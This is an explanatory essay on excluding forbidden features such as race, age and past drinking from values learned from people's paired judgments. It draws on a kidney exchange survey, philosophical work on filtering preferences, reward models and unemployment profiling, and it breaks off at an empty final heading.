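# Excluding forbidden features from values learned from human judgments

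## Learning values from judgments, and the features that must not count

Value learning means fitting a model of what people value to their judgments, ratings or choices, so that a computer system can act on it. A typical judgment is a choice between two patients who need the only available kidney. One is 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The other is 70 and had one drink a month. Neither has any other major health problem. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put choices like this to people recruited online and turned the answers into weights for a kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

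People draw on all their beliefs when they answer such a question. Some will favor the younger patient, some will hold the drinking against him, and some would count race if the descriptions mentioned it. Race is the standard example of an excluded feature, which is a fact about a person that law, policy or an agreed moral rule bars from affecting the decision. People disagree about whether age and drinking should also be excluded. Somebody has to enforce whatever exclusions are chosen, because fitting a model to people's judgments does not separate their values from their prejudices.

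### From choices to weights

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every option i has a positive score p_i, and

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Suppose 100 people judge each pairing of three patients, a, b and c. In the example that Freedman and colleagues work through, the best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c:

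- a beats b 63 times in 100; the scores predict 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57) ≈ 0.64
- a beats c 72 times in 100; the scores predict 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.40) ≈ 0.71
- b beats c 58 times in 100; the scores predict 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) ≈ 0.59

The predictions are slightly off because a's score is set to 1.00 by convention, which leaves two free numbers to match three frequencies. Only the ratios between scores matter, since doubling all three scores leaves every prediction the same. The scores also don't measure how much better it would be to save one patient than another. If nearly everyone picks a over b, a's score will be many times b's, even if each of those people found it a close call.

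A second version of the model scores the features of patients instead of whole patients. In its usual form the logarithm of the score is a weighted sum:

log p_i = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + … + β_k x_ik

Each x records a fact about patient i (1 for heavy drinking and 0 for light, say), and each β is the weight the fit assigns to that fact. A weight of −0.7 on heavy drinking would give a heavy drinker odds of about one to two against an otherwise identical light drinker, since e^−0.7 is about 0.5. If race is one of the x's and respondents tend to favor white patients, the fit will assign a weight to race in the same way. If both patients in every pair have the same race, the race term cancels and the answers provide no direct information about its weight.

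Engineers use the same formula to train reward models, which score a language model's responses. People compare two responses to one prompt and pick the better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number, a weighted sum of the model's internal features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). With those features held fixed, the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Engineers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. As in the kidney case, only differences in score affect the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every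 predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot settle whether one group's prompts should score higher overall than another's. The designer of a weighted-feature kidney model can delete its column for drinking, whereas a reward model's internal features have no labels.

### How a feature can matter

Deleting the column for race stops direct use, in which the model gives race a weight of its own, but race can still affect who gets the kidney.

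An excluded feature can still influence the learned values, for example through a proxy. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about an excluded one, as a postcode may about race. If respondents saw each patient's race and the modeler deleted it afterwards, the postcode will take on part of race's weight when the model is fitted. Respondents who never saw race may still guess it from the postcode and answer accordingly.

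Prediction works the other way around, with the decision-maker using an excluded feature to estimate something permitted, such as how many years of life a transplant will add. Age predicts life expectancy, so a respondent who picks the younger patient may care only about the years gained. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in a February 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, gave two uglier examples, in which the forecasts may even have been accurate. In the first, which he imagined, an unprejudiced admissions committee at a Texas law school just after the Second World War might have turned away black applicants on the ground that commercial firms would lose clients if they hired black lawyers. The second is real. President Lowell of Harvard argued for a quota on Jewish students, on the theory that they were less likely than others to become leaders.

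Finally, results can be unequal even when nobody uses the feature in any form. Dworkin describes a government that lets unemployment rise to hold down inflation. Race plays no part in the reasoning, yet black workers bear more of the burden because employers fire them first.

American law divides these routes into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of their race or another protected feature. Disparate impact is a policy's disproportionate effect on a group. Under disparate-impact liability, an organization is responsible for that effect "even without evidence of intentional discrimination" (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*). Direct use of race is disparate treatment. Using race as a predictor generally is too, because the decision still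 depends on race even if the prediction is accurate. Unequal results that arise without any use of race can only be disparate impact. Using a proxy such as postcode is disparate treatment if an official does it to keep black applicants out, but can only be disparate impact if the aim is to save on travel costs.

The second heading now covers much less than it did. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including hospitals. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that federal agencies had interpreted it to cover discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory purposes. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact provisions in any statute or regulation (summarized in Thompson Coburn's *DOJ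 Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*). That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in July 2026, arguing that the effects provisions went beyond the statute and gave institutions a reason to balance their numbers by race. A transplant program therefore no longer breaks HHS's Title VI rules solely because its learned weights disadvantage black patients. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and HHS will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

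### Filtering preferences before counting them

A fitted score combines many people's answers, and combining them is a moral choice as well as a statistical one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Bradley-Terry reward learning "can behave like a hidden social welfare function", that is, a rule for adding up the preferences of people who disagree. Philosophers and economists argued about such rules long before anyone trained a reward model, and much of the argument was about whether to count racist or malicious preferences at all.

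Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, collects the standard examples. Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence a prejudiced majority finds disagreeable. If we add up everyone's satisfaction, removing the minority may give the highest total. Amartya Sen compared two societies with identical levels of utility. A poor man is better off in the first because the government has given him some of a rich man's wealth, and in the second because the government lets him torture the rich man, which he enjoys. A theory that ranks societies only by utility has to rank the two equally.

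R. M. Hare defended counting every preference, even a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews. He called cases where that desire outweighs the Jews' suffering fantastic, since no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. Chang replies that even a mild desire can outweigh the suffering if there are enough Nazis and few enough Jews. Hare's defense is weaker still for a survey of paired choices, because it relies on the victims' suffering being more intense than the majority's distaste, and a paired choice does not record intensity. Each respondent gets one vote per pair, so a large group with a mild prejudice outvotes a small group that would be gravely harmed.

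In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi keeps the utilitarian sum of preferences but restricts which preferences count. He begins with a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that the final criterion for what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants. He then replaces preferences that rest on factual error, careless reasoning or passing emotion with those the person would have after careful thought with full information. He also excludes preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even if they survive that test. He argues that our obligation to care about other people's preferences comes from goodwill toward them, and that no amount of goodwill toward X can oblige anyone to help X hurt Y out of ill will. X remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so his other preferences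 still count.

This test depends on a respondent's motive, but surveys record only choices. A respondent who passes over the heavy drinker may despise drinkers or may expect the new kidney to fail sooner, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases. Harsanyi himself noted that no one had yet written a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good, from external preferences, which are for the assignment of goods to other people. Suppose many healthy citizens are racists who would rather see scarce medicine go to a white man who needs it than to a black man who needs it more. If officials count that preference, they make the black man's chances depend on what others think of him and no longer treat him as an equal. Kindly external preferences also distort the count. When people who never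 swim vote for a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's wish counts twice.

Strictly applied, this would exclude the whole kidney survey, because the respondents are not competing for the kidney and every answer is about giving it to somebody else. A defender of such surveys has to argue that respondents are making moral judgments, which differ from ordinary preferences. Harsanyi supports this argument by distinguishing a person's everyday preferences from their moral preferences, which they have when they take an impartial attitude and give everybody's interests the same weight. On that view, an answer swayed by race fails as a moral judgment, so the analyst can drop it and keep the rest.

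Dworkin thought that personal and external preferences are sometimes so entangled that no practical test will separate them. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own company, but it usually depends on contempt for black people as a group. Dworkin concluded that where prejudice is widespread, it pervades personal preferences too. He gave the same answer to the Texas committee's argument from commercial value. Race predicted a lawyer's commercial value only because clients were prejudiced, so the argument relied on that prejudice. He did not object to using race as such, and the same essay defends a law school that gave preference to minority applicants, since the case for doing so need not rest on anyone's contempt. A list of excluded features, by contrast, bars a feature whatever the reason for using it.

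Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argued that utilitarians should see whether they can clean "dirty" preferences before turning to rights for protection. He contrasts output filters, which rule out certain decisions whatever people want, with input filters, which refuse to count certain preferences. Legal rights mostly filter outputs. Goodin favors filtering inputs, arguing that a state that counts degrading preferences has already disrespected their targets, even if a right later blocks the result. He adds in a footnote that if an option is removed from the start, people's prejudices can still shape how they choose among the remaining options. This matters for surveys, because racial attitudes can affect answers about postcodes or drinking even when the questionnaire never mentions race.

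In some settings, people launder some of their own preferences. Goodin cites anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand, where villagers' votes on public works often differed from what they had said beforehand, and concern for the community grew as the discussion went on. Someone comparing pairs of patients alone at a computer has no such discussion.

### Who writes the list

One objection to this filtering is that it defeats the purpose of asking people, which was to let their values set the weights. If someone else decides which of those values should count, the weights express that person's values, and the survey makes the weights seem to have public support that they lack.

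Part of the complaint is easy to answer, because Harsanyi's preference autonomy covers only what is good for the person who has the preference. A wish that another patient go without a kidney falls outside it. Excluding such wishes also leaves everyone with a say, since their other preferences still count.

Goodin's fuller reply is that most laundering can be justified by the preferences of the same people whose answers it discards. A choice may not reflect what someone wants, because he lacked information. People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. They may also have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone knows that race sways him and wishes it did not. Sometimes such a wish is only implicit in the other things he wants. Goodin's remaining argument concerns why officials count preferences. If they do it out of sympathy for people, sympathy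 cannot require them to satisfy sadists. Preferences about preferences are the most useful of these grounds for eliciting judgments, because a designer can ask people about them. Freedman and colleagues did something close to this when they had participants name the features that should and should not count before anyone compared patients.

The bargain of mutual restraint works only among people who may someday need one another's restraint. Goodin concedes that majorities will never need it from some persistent minorities, who are the people who most need the protection of an exclusion list. Only moral principle can then explain why a majority puts up with the rule.

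He also relies on elections. Officials who disregard some of what voters ask for must face those voters later, and will stay in office if the public comes to approve. This reply can defend a legislature that bans the use of race, but the complaint still largely applies to a software company that draws up its own list of forbidden features, because the company doesn't face voters.

### Three filters

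Designers have three main ways to keep an excluded feature out of learned values.

Constraint-based exclusion takes place before or during model fitting. The designer leaves the forbidden feature out of the questions or the model, or fits the model under a rule that limits the feature's influence.

Counterfactual fairness requires each decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person's excluded feature had been different. To apply it, the designer needs an account of what else about the person would then have been different.

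A post-hoc audit tests whether a finished model depends on the excluded feature. For instance, the auditor may submit matched pairs, which are cases or prompts identical except for that feature, and compare the model's outputs.

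## Kidney exchange: participants choose which patient features may count

Freedman and colleagues asked one group of people which facts about a patient may affect who gets a kidney. They then asked a second group to compare patients described only by facts the first group had accepted. This is constraint-based exclusion at the earliest stage, before the comparisons are collected. The conference version appeared in 2018, and the 2020 journal version added a table of the features people named.

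Kidney exchanges already favor some patients over others. Committees often set the weights ad hoc, and the main US exchange considers which hospital registered a patient and whether the patient once donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues wanted to show that the weights could come from the public instead.

### Drawing up the list

In the first stage, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short description of the kidney waiting list. They imagined that a country was writing a new allocation policy. Each worker was to name four patient features that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded features that the US exchange's algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. The journal version lists these categories:

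| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioral (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (such as cancer prognosis) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (life expectancy, quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

A category qualified if more people wanted it considered than wanted it excluded. All eight categories passed, so this test ruled none of them out of the second survey. The researchers then kept only the top three, cutting the list where mentions dropped steeply from 44 to 18. They dropped criminal record and dependents because few people mentioned them, although most of those who did wanted them considered.

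Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the number of mentions depends on what comes to participants' minds. They suggest that 30 participants might have said yes to criminal record if asked directly. A rule based on the share in favor would have produced a different list, because nine of the 53 mentions of general health were against using it, compared with one of nine for expected future and none of six for attitude. The researchers also concede that they probably inflated the count for age by giving it as an example of a feature a policy might consider. They chose age because it had come up often in informal trials and US kidney policy already used it to some extent.

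Race was excluded at this stage. Freedman and colleagues report that most participants did not find it acceptable, but they give no count. Their table covers only categories with more support than opposition. The survey asked for 400 "ought not" answers, and the eight categories in the table account for 37. Some of the rest may have been blank or may have named medical features that the researchers discarded. Even so, the published results show much more about what participants wanted to include than about what they wanted to exclude.

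### Comparing the patients

For the second stage, the researchers turned each category into a feature with two values. Age was 30 or 70. Behavioral health was how much the patient drank before diagnosis, either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, because drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. General health was either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission, which they picked because it is well known and unrelated to the kidneys. The researchers chose these examples themselves, so the first group had approved behavioral health as a category but had not voted on drinking in particular.

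Three features with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 workers each judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices. Freedman and colleagues then fitted both versions of the Bradley-Terry model, one that scores each patient directly and one that scores patients through the weights of their features.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Direct score | Feature-based score |
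|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
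| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects an apparent error in both published versions. The published rows run from the most preferred patient to the least, but the feature-based scores seem to be listed in order of patient ID. In a feature-based model where the best patient scores 1, a patient with two drawbacks must score the product of the scores for each drawback alone. The published table gives 0.132 for the young patient with cancer and 0.291 for the young heavy drinker. The young heavy drinker with cancer should therefore score 0.038, but that score appears beside a healthy 70-year-old light drinker. When the scores are assigned to patients by ID, every product is correct and the ranking matches that of the direct scores.

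On this reading, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer in remission by 0.29. Age therefore counts most against a patient and cancer least.

### Striking out drinking after the fit

If a hospital adopted these weights and its lawyers then ruled that past drinking must not count, the hospital would only need to change the feature-based model's factor for heavy drinking from 0.13 to 1.

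Take two 30-year-olds, a light drinker with skin cancer in remission and a heavy drinker who is otherwise healthy. Under the original weights the light drinker wins with probability

0.291 / (0.291 + 0.132) ≈ 0.69

With drinking struck out, the second patient's score rises to 1 and the probability becomes

0.291 / (0.291 + 1) ≈ 0.23

The deletion also makes age decisive in some pairs where it was not before. A healthy 70-year-old light drinker is chosen over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer about 70% of the time under the original weights, and about 23% of the time after the deletion. Of the 28 pairs, 21 keep their order, four become ties and three reverse, each time in favor of the heavy drinker.

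Heavy drinking multiplies a patient's direct score by between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on age and cancer, so a single factor of 0.13 is a fair summary. But there is no separate drinking factor in the eight direct scores to delete, so a designer who has only those scores must first decide how to average them.

Deleting the drinking feature works this well because every combination of age, drinking and cancer appears equally often in the survey. Drinking therefore carries no information about the other two features, and their weights don't reflect any of its influence. Features in real records are usually correlated, so deleting one is much less effective, as the unemployment case in the next section shows.

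### Breaking ties between matchings

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a willing donor of type B, and two patients of type B each have a donor of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the other two, but not with both, so one of those two must stay unmatched. An ordinary matching algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, but Freedman and colleagues' version uses the scores.

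The algorithm runs twice. The first run finds the largest number of patients who can receive kidneys that day, without using the patients' profiles. The second run picks the matching with the highest total score among those that help that many patients. A swap among three patients is therefore always chosen over a swap between two, however high the two patients' scores. Freedman and colleagues set this limit because nobody in their survey had compared groups of different sizes.

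They tested the result in a simulated exchange, with 20 runs of five simulated years each and a new matching every day. They made half the planned transplants fail, to imitate late medical and logistical problems. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every type of patient did about equally well without the scores, but with them the exchange matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Almost all of the difference was in hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

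In another test, the researchers replaced the scores with eight nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matchings barely changed. If only the ranking matters, then shrinking the weight of a forbidden feature achieves little. Even a tiny weight on race would decide between two patients who are otherwise alike, so a forbidden feature's weight has to be exactly zero.

### Public approval and the law

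Participants excluded race, as the law usually does, but their other choices may conflict with the law. Of the 100 people surveyed, 80 wanted age to count, but a country that forbids age discrimination in health care would have to remove it. Participants also kept a category that includes drug use. The survey measures which features people find acceptable, and the procedure doesn't check whether using those features is legal.

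It doesn't protect minorities among the participants either. Judging by the published counts, between 10 and 24 of the 100 said at least one of the three chosen categories shouldn't count, but the second survey used all three.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part, and would give participants access to expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They are less sure about the right mix of people, since medical training does not obviously help in judging whether having small children should matter.

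They also warn that leaving race out of the descriptions keeps the algorithm from learning to use it directly but still allows "more subtle and hidden forms of bias". Such bias had few ways to enter this survey, because the descriptions gave only a patient's initials, age, drinking and other health problems. Still, respondents may have pictured a particular kind of person when they read "5 alcoholic drinks per day". Skin cancer is also far more common among white people, so a penalty for it would fall mostly on them, even if no respondent was thinking about race.

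### The reasons behind the list

A count of mentions doesn't show why people want a feature included or excluded. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Each interviewee imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules and said which features the rules should and should not consider. Almost all of them ruled out features such as race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting, citing equity. This supports Freedman and colleagues' claim about race, for which they gave no figure, though the sample is small.

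Almost everyone also brought up age unprompted, so the example in the instructions was probably not the only reason it appeared on the earlier list. But for many interviewees, age mattered only as a predictor of something else. Eight used it as a stand-in for life expectancy, and others thought older patients were more likely to suffer complications. Five worried about discrimination against older people, and two of them proposed, as a compromise, counting age only against patients much older than the other candidates.

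If age is only a stand-in for another feature, a designer can omit age and show that feature instead. Keswani and colleagues did this in their interviews by comparing patients on the years of life each could expect to gain from the transplant, without giving their ages. This stops respondents from penalizing old age for its own sake, but older patients will still tend to lose because they usually have fewer years to gain.

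Interviewees disagreed about whether a patient's lifestyle should count, and those who wanted it to count gave different reasons. Some treated past smoking or drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Others held patients accountable for what they had done. One said that past behavior should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned. Still others wanted to ignore past behavior, or to consider only whether the patient had sought treatment for an addiction.

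Some interviewees identified proxies on their own. Three objected to using criminal records because of existing systemic biases, which kidney allocation could make worse. Another advised caution about obesity where it reflects a patient's social and economic circumstances. A survey that only counts "ought" and "ought not" answers cannot record such qualifications.

### Blame or prognosis

Freedman and colleagues' data cannot separate blame for heavy drinking from predictions about how the new kidney will fare. Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, separated the two by holding the patients' prognosis constant. In one experiment, with 445 participants in the final sample, Patient A had never engaged in an unhealthy habit and Patient B had often engaged in it. B had stopped after the diagnosis, was unlikely to relapse, and had the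 same prospect of recovery and life expectancy as A. Participants could give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random.

When the habit was heavy drinking and both patients had known that it could cause kidney failure, 70% of participants chose A, who had never drunk heavily, and 7% chose B. When neither patient had known and neither could easily have found out, 62% chose A and fewer than 1% chose B. The rest preferred a random choice. Participants were told explicitly that B's prospects were equal, though some may not have believed it. A good part of the weight they gave to drinking therefore probably reflects blame.

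Chan and colleagues also asked the same participants whether it would be unfair to decide based on B's drinking. The average answers were close to neutral, between 3.8 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Drinking would have been a borderline case if a designer had used that question as the filter, even though it swayed most of the actual choices. Participants who thought people have more control over such habits were less likely to call the decision unfair. So whether drinking gets onto a list of permitted features depends partly on what people believe about addiction, and those factual beliefs could be wrong.

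In another experiment, 188 people judged patients who had missed a kidney transplant because of an unhealthy habit. They held patients considerably less responsible for missing it if they had given up the habit after the diagnosis. The profiles in Freedman and colleagues' survey mentioned only drinking before the diagnosis and left out whether patients had known the risk, so the survey's single weight on drinking averages over distinctions that people care about.

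Chan and colleagues say that surveys cannot settle whether blame should count. An act consequentialist, who judges each decision only by its effects, would treat past drinking as at most evidence about the future. A rule consequentialist, who asks which general rules would have good effects if people knew them, could defend giving drinkers lower priority because it might discourage drinking. Critics object that doctors rarely know enough to judge responsibility, and that a patient who may die as a result deserves a hearing. Chan and colleagues reply that allocation differs from punishment, because the patient loses the kidney only when someone else needs it too, and that a policy could presume responsibility and let patients argue for exceptions. That reply works better for a committee than for a fitted score based on drinks per day, which gives patients no way to explain their circumstances.

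### Forced choices and changing answers

Freedman and colleagues' participants had to pick one patient in every pair. Someone who thought drinking should never decide such a case could not say so when the two patients differed only in their drinking. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of forcing a choice, using 15 questions about who should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could choose a coin flip instead.

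The second group chose the coin in about 30% of its answers. The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes in the forced group. In the second group, that patient received 77% with the coin flips split evenly between the two patients and 89% with them left out. If people had flipped the coin only because they were torn between equally good options, the even split should have matched the forced group's 83%. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people flip coins for several reasons, including conflict between a patient's good and bad points. Some may be refusing to let the listed features decide, and a forced-choice survey would count their answers as votes on those same features.

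People also change their minds. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated the same six pairs in every session. Participants gave the same answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from their own usual answer 10 to 15% of the time on controversial pairs. Of the 52 participants in the larger study, five were consistent throughout. Inconsistent answers took longer, so haste does not seem to be the cause. Participants wavered most when their own estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

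Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people and about 88% for models fitted to a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule. One session is therefore an unreliable basis for an individual's weights. Averaging over 289 people will cancel much of this inconsistency, and Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether group results are also unstable. But in an exchange where only the ranking matters, a small change in scores can reverse the priority of two closely scored patients.

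None of these studies asked participants a second time which features should count at all. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions during a single conversation, so answers to that question may change too. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore those due to inattention or bias, but two conflicting answers aren't enough to tell which kind of change occurred.

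### What exclusion costs in accuracy

The kidney survey has no outside standard of accuracy, because its purpose was to find out what people value. But when a model predicts an outcome, excluding a feature can make its predictions worse. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), for models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They used records from Broward County, Florida, with nine features that included prior offenses, details of the current charge, juvenile record, age, sex and race.

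For each feature, 200 American workers on Mechanical Turk said whether it was fair to use. They answered again assuming the feature made predictions more accurate, and a third time assuming it made false predictions of high risk more common for one group, such as African Americans. The workers rated the current charge and prior offenses as fairest, the juvenile record lower, and age, sex and race lowest. Approval rose when they assumed better accuracy and fell sharply when they assumed more false predictions of high risk for one group.

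Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined the fairness of a model's inputs as the share of people who accept all of them. This is stricter than the rule in the kidney survey, which judged each category separately. Adding a feature can therefore never raise a model's fairness, and a model that uses no features is perfectly fair but useless. They trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine features and looked for the most accurate one at each level of fairness.

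Most of the gain in accuracy came first from prior offenses and then from age. Few people objected to using prior offenses, but the researchers could use age only by allowing features that 55% of the workers objected to. Accuracy then leveled off because the remaining features added little. In these data, excluding age reduced accuracy considerably more than excluding race, which had almost no effect.

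The models with the most acceptable inputs also had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute this to the features people approved of, which happened to be almost unrelated to race in their data. They warn that the result may not hold where approved features are correlated with race.

Age got little support here but strong support in the kidney survey, although both studies recruited on Mechanical Turk and age is a strong predictor in both settings. People apparently accept using age to predict how long a patient will live but object to using it to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of permitted features made for one decision may therefore be wrong for another.

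The list also depends on what people know when they draw it up. Freedman and colleagues' first group chose features without learning that the resulting priorities would nearly double some patients' chances relative to others. In the criminal justice survey, information about effects changed many answers. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the very liberal workers' approval fell far more when a feature increased the disparity between groups.

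## Unemployment profiling: recording a forbidden feature in order to remove it

Deleting the drinking weight from the kidney survey left the other weights intact because the researchers had shown every combination of features equally often. Records of real decisions and outcomes are rarely so balanced, which is a problem for American unemployment offices when they predict who will be out of work for a long time. Under Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a program set up in 1993, states score people who claim unemployment benefits by how long they will probably be unemployed or how likely they are to use up their benefits. Black, Smith and colleagues explain in a study of the program in Kentucky that claimants with high scores must take employment and training services early on to keep their benefits. Kentucky sorts claimants into 20 equal bands by predicted risk, calls in the top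 band first and works downward until the money runs out.

Unemployment profiling models predict who will stay unemployed rather than fit human judgments, but removing a feature takes the same arithmetic in both cases. Race is a useful predictor even if nobody at the unemployment office is prejudiced. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) describes a small Minnesota study in which non-white claimants had less success finding work, and cites a large literature showing that employers discriminate. A model trained on who stayed unemployed will reflect that discrimination.

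### Three ways to handle a forbidden predictor

Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) uses data from the program to study how a modeler should handle two kinds of features. Rules often forbid the first kind outright, such as race, sex and age. The second kind, such as postcodes and credit scores, is usually legal but contentious because it correlates with the first.

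A state could use the forbidden features both to fit the model and to score claimants, which gives the best predictions but discriminates directly. It could instead drop them before fitting, which is common in practice. Van Landeghem and colleagues report that employment services complying with European data protection law have adopted rules against putting gender, age or ethnicity in the model. Pope and Sydnor proposed a third option, which can be called "fit-then-fix". The state includes the forbidden features when it fits the model, so that each gets its own weight. When it scores claimants, it sets each of those features to its population average for everyone.

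Van Landeghem and colleagues report that in Pope and Sydnor's example, fit-then-fix cut the black share of the high-risk group from 22% to 16%. The method predicts less accurately than a model that uses race, because race helps predict who will stay unemployed. Pope and Sydnor compare it with a stricter remedy that also bans the contentious features, and they report that fit-then-fix removes the proxy effects while losing less accuracy than the ban would.

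State models had little accuracy to lose. One measure of their accuracy gives 0 to random selection and 1 to a perfect model. If 20% of all claimants exhaust their benefits, and 60% of the highest-scoring fifth do, the model scores 1 − (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. In the last large review of state models that Van Landeghem and colleagues cite, the best scored about 0.25 and the worst below 0.1.

Whether a fall from 22% to 16% is an improvement depends on what happens to the people in the high-risk group. If the state sends them to demanding compulsory courses, black claimants had to do extra work under the old model because employers discriminated against them. If the courses are helpful, the new model gives less of that help to people who do face longer unemployment. Van Landeghem and colleagues suggest that inviting more minority jobseekers raises fewer ethical questions when the program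 mainly offers opportunities. The statistical method is the same in either case, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether a high score brings a burden or a benefit.

### Why dropping the feature fails

Suppose a hospital fits a linear model to the scores that its committees gave past kidney patients. The committees subtracted 0.8 from the score of anyone in group R and gave postcode no weight. Group R makes up 70% of patients in postcode A and 10% in postcode B. The hospital's lawyers have the column for R deleted before the fit.

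The model now sees that patients from A scored lower on average, and postcode is the only feature left that can explain it. The weight it gives to living in A rather than B is

true weight of postcode + weight of R × (share of R in A − share of R in B)

= 0 + (−0.8) × (0.7 − 0.1) = −0.48

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: a feature missing from the model passes part of its effect to the features correlated with it. If the hospital fits with R in the data instead, R gets its −0.8 and postcode returns to zero. The hospital then gives every patient the same value for R. With equally many patients in each postcode, the average value is 0.4, so everyone loses 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. For patients who are otherwise alike, the scores relative to an unpenalized patient are:

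| Patient | Past decisions | R dropped before the fit | Fitted with R, then fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In R, postcode A | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.32 |
| Not in R, postcode A | 0 | −0.56 | −0.32 |
| In R, postcode B | −0.80 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Not in R, postcode B | 0 | −0.08 | −0.32 |

Dropping R shrinks the average gap between the groups from 0.80 to 0.30. But because of who their neighbors are, the model now penalizes patients in postcode A who don't belong to R. The committees never penalized these patients.

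The model that drops R still reproduces past data more accurately than fit-then-fix. Its mean squared error is 0.096, against 0.154, and the whole difference comes from using postcode to guess who belongs to R. The hospital loses nothing by giving up this accuracy, since it doesn't want to reproduce that part of its committees' decisions. But the lost accuracy matters to an unemployment office, because it is trying to predict what will actually happen.

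Banning postcode as well would solve the hospital's problem only if postcode never mattered for a good reason. Suppose the committees had also subtracted 0.3 from patients in postcode A because they live too far away to reach the hospital quickly. Dropping R alone now gives postcode A a weight of −0.78, and dropping both features gives it none. Fit-then-fix gives it −0.3, the amount the committees subtracted for distance. Pope and Sydnor claimed this advantage for their method over a ban on contentious features.

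*Big Data and Discrimination*, a law review article with a simulation based on real mortgage data, found that limiting which characteristics an algorithm may use can have little effect on disparities and can even widen price gaps.

### What fit-then-fix assumes

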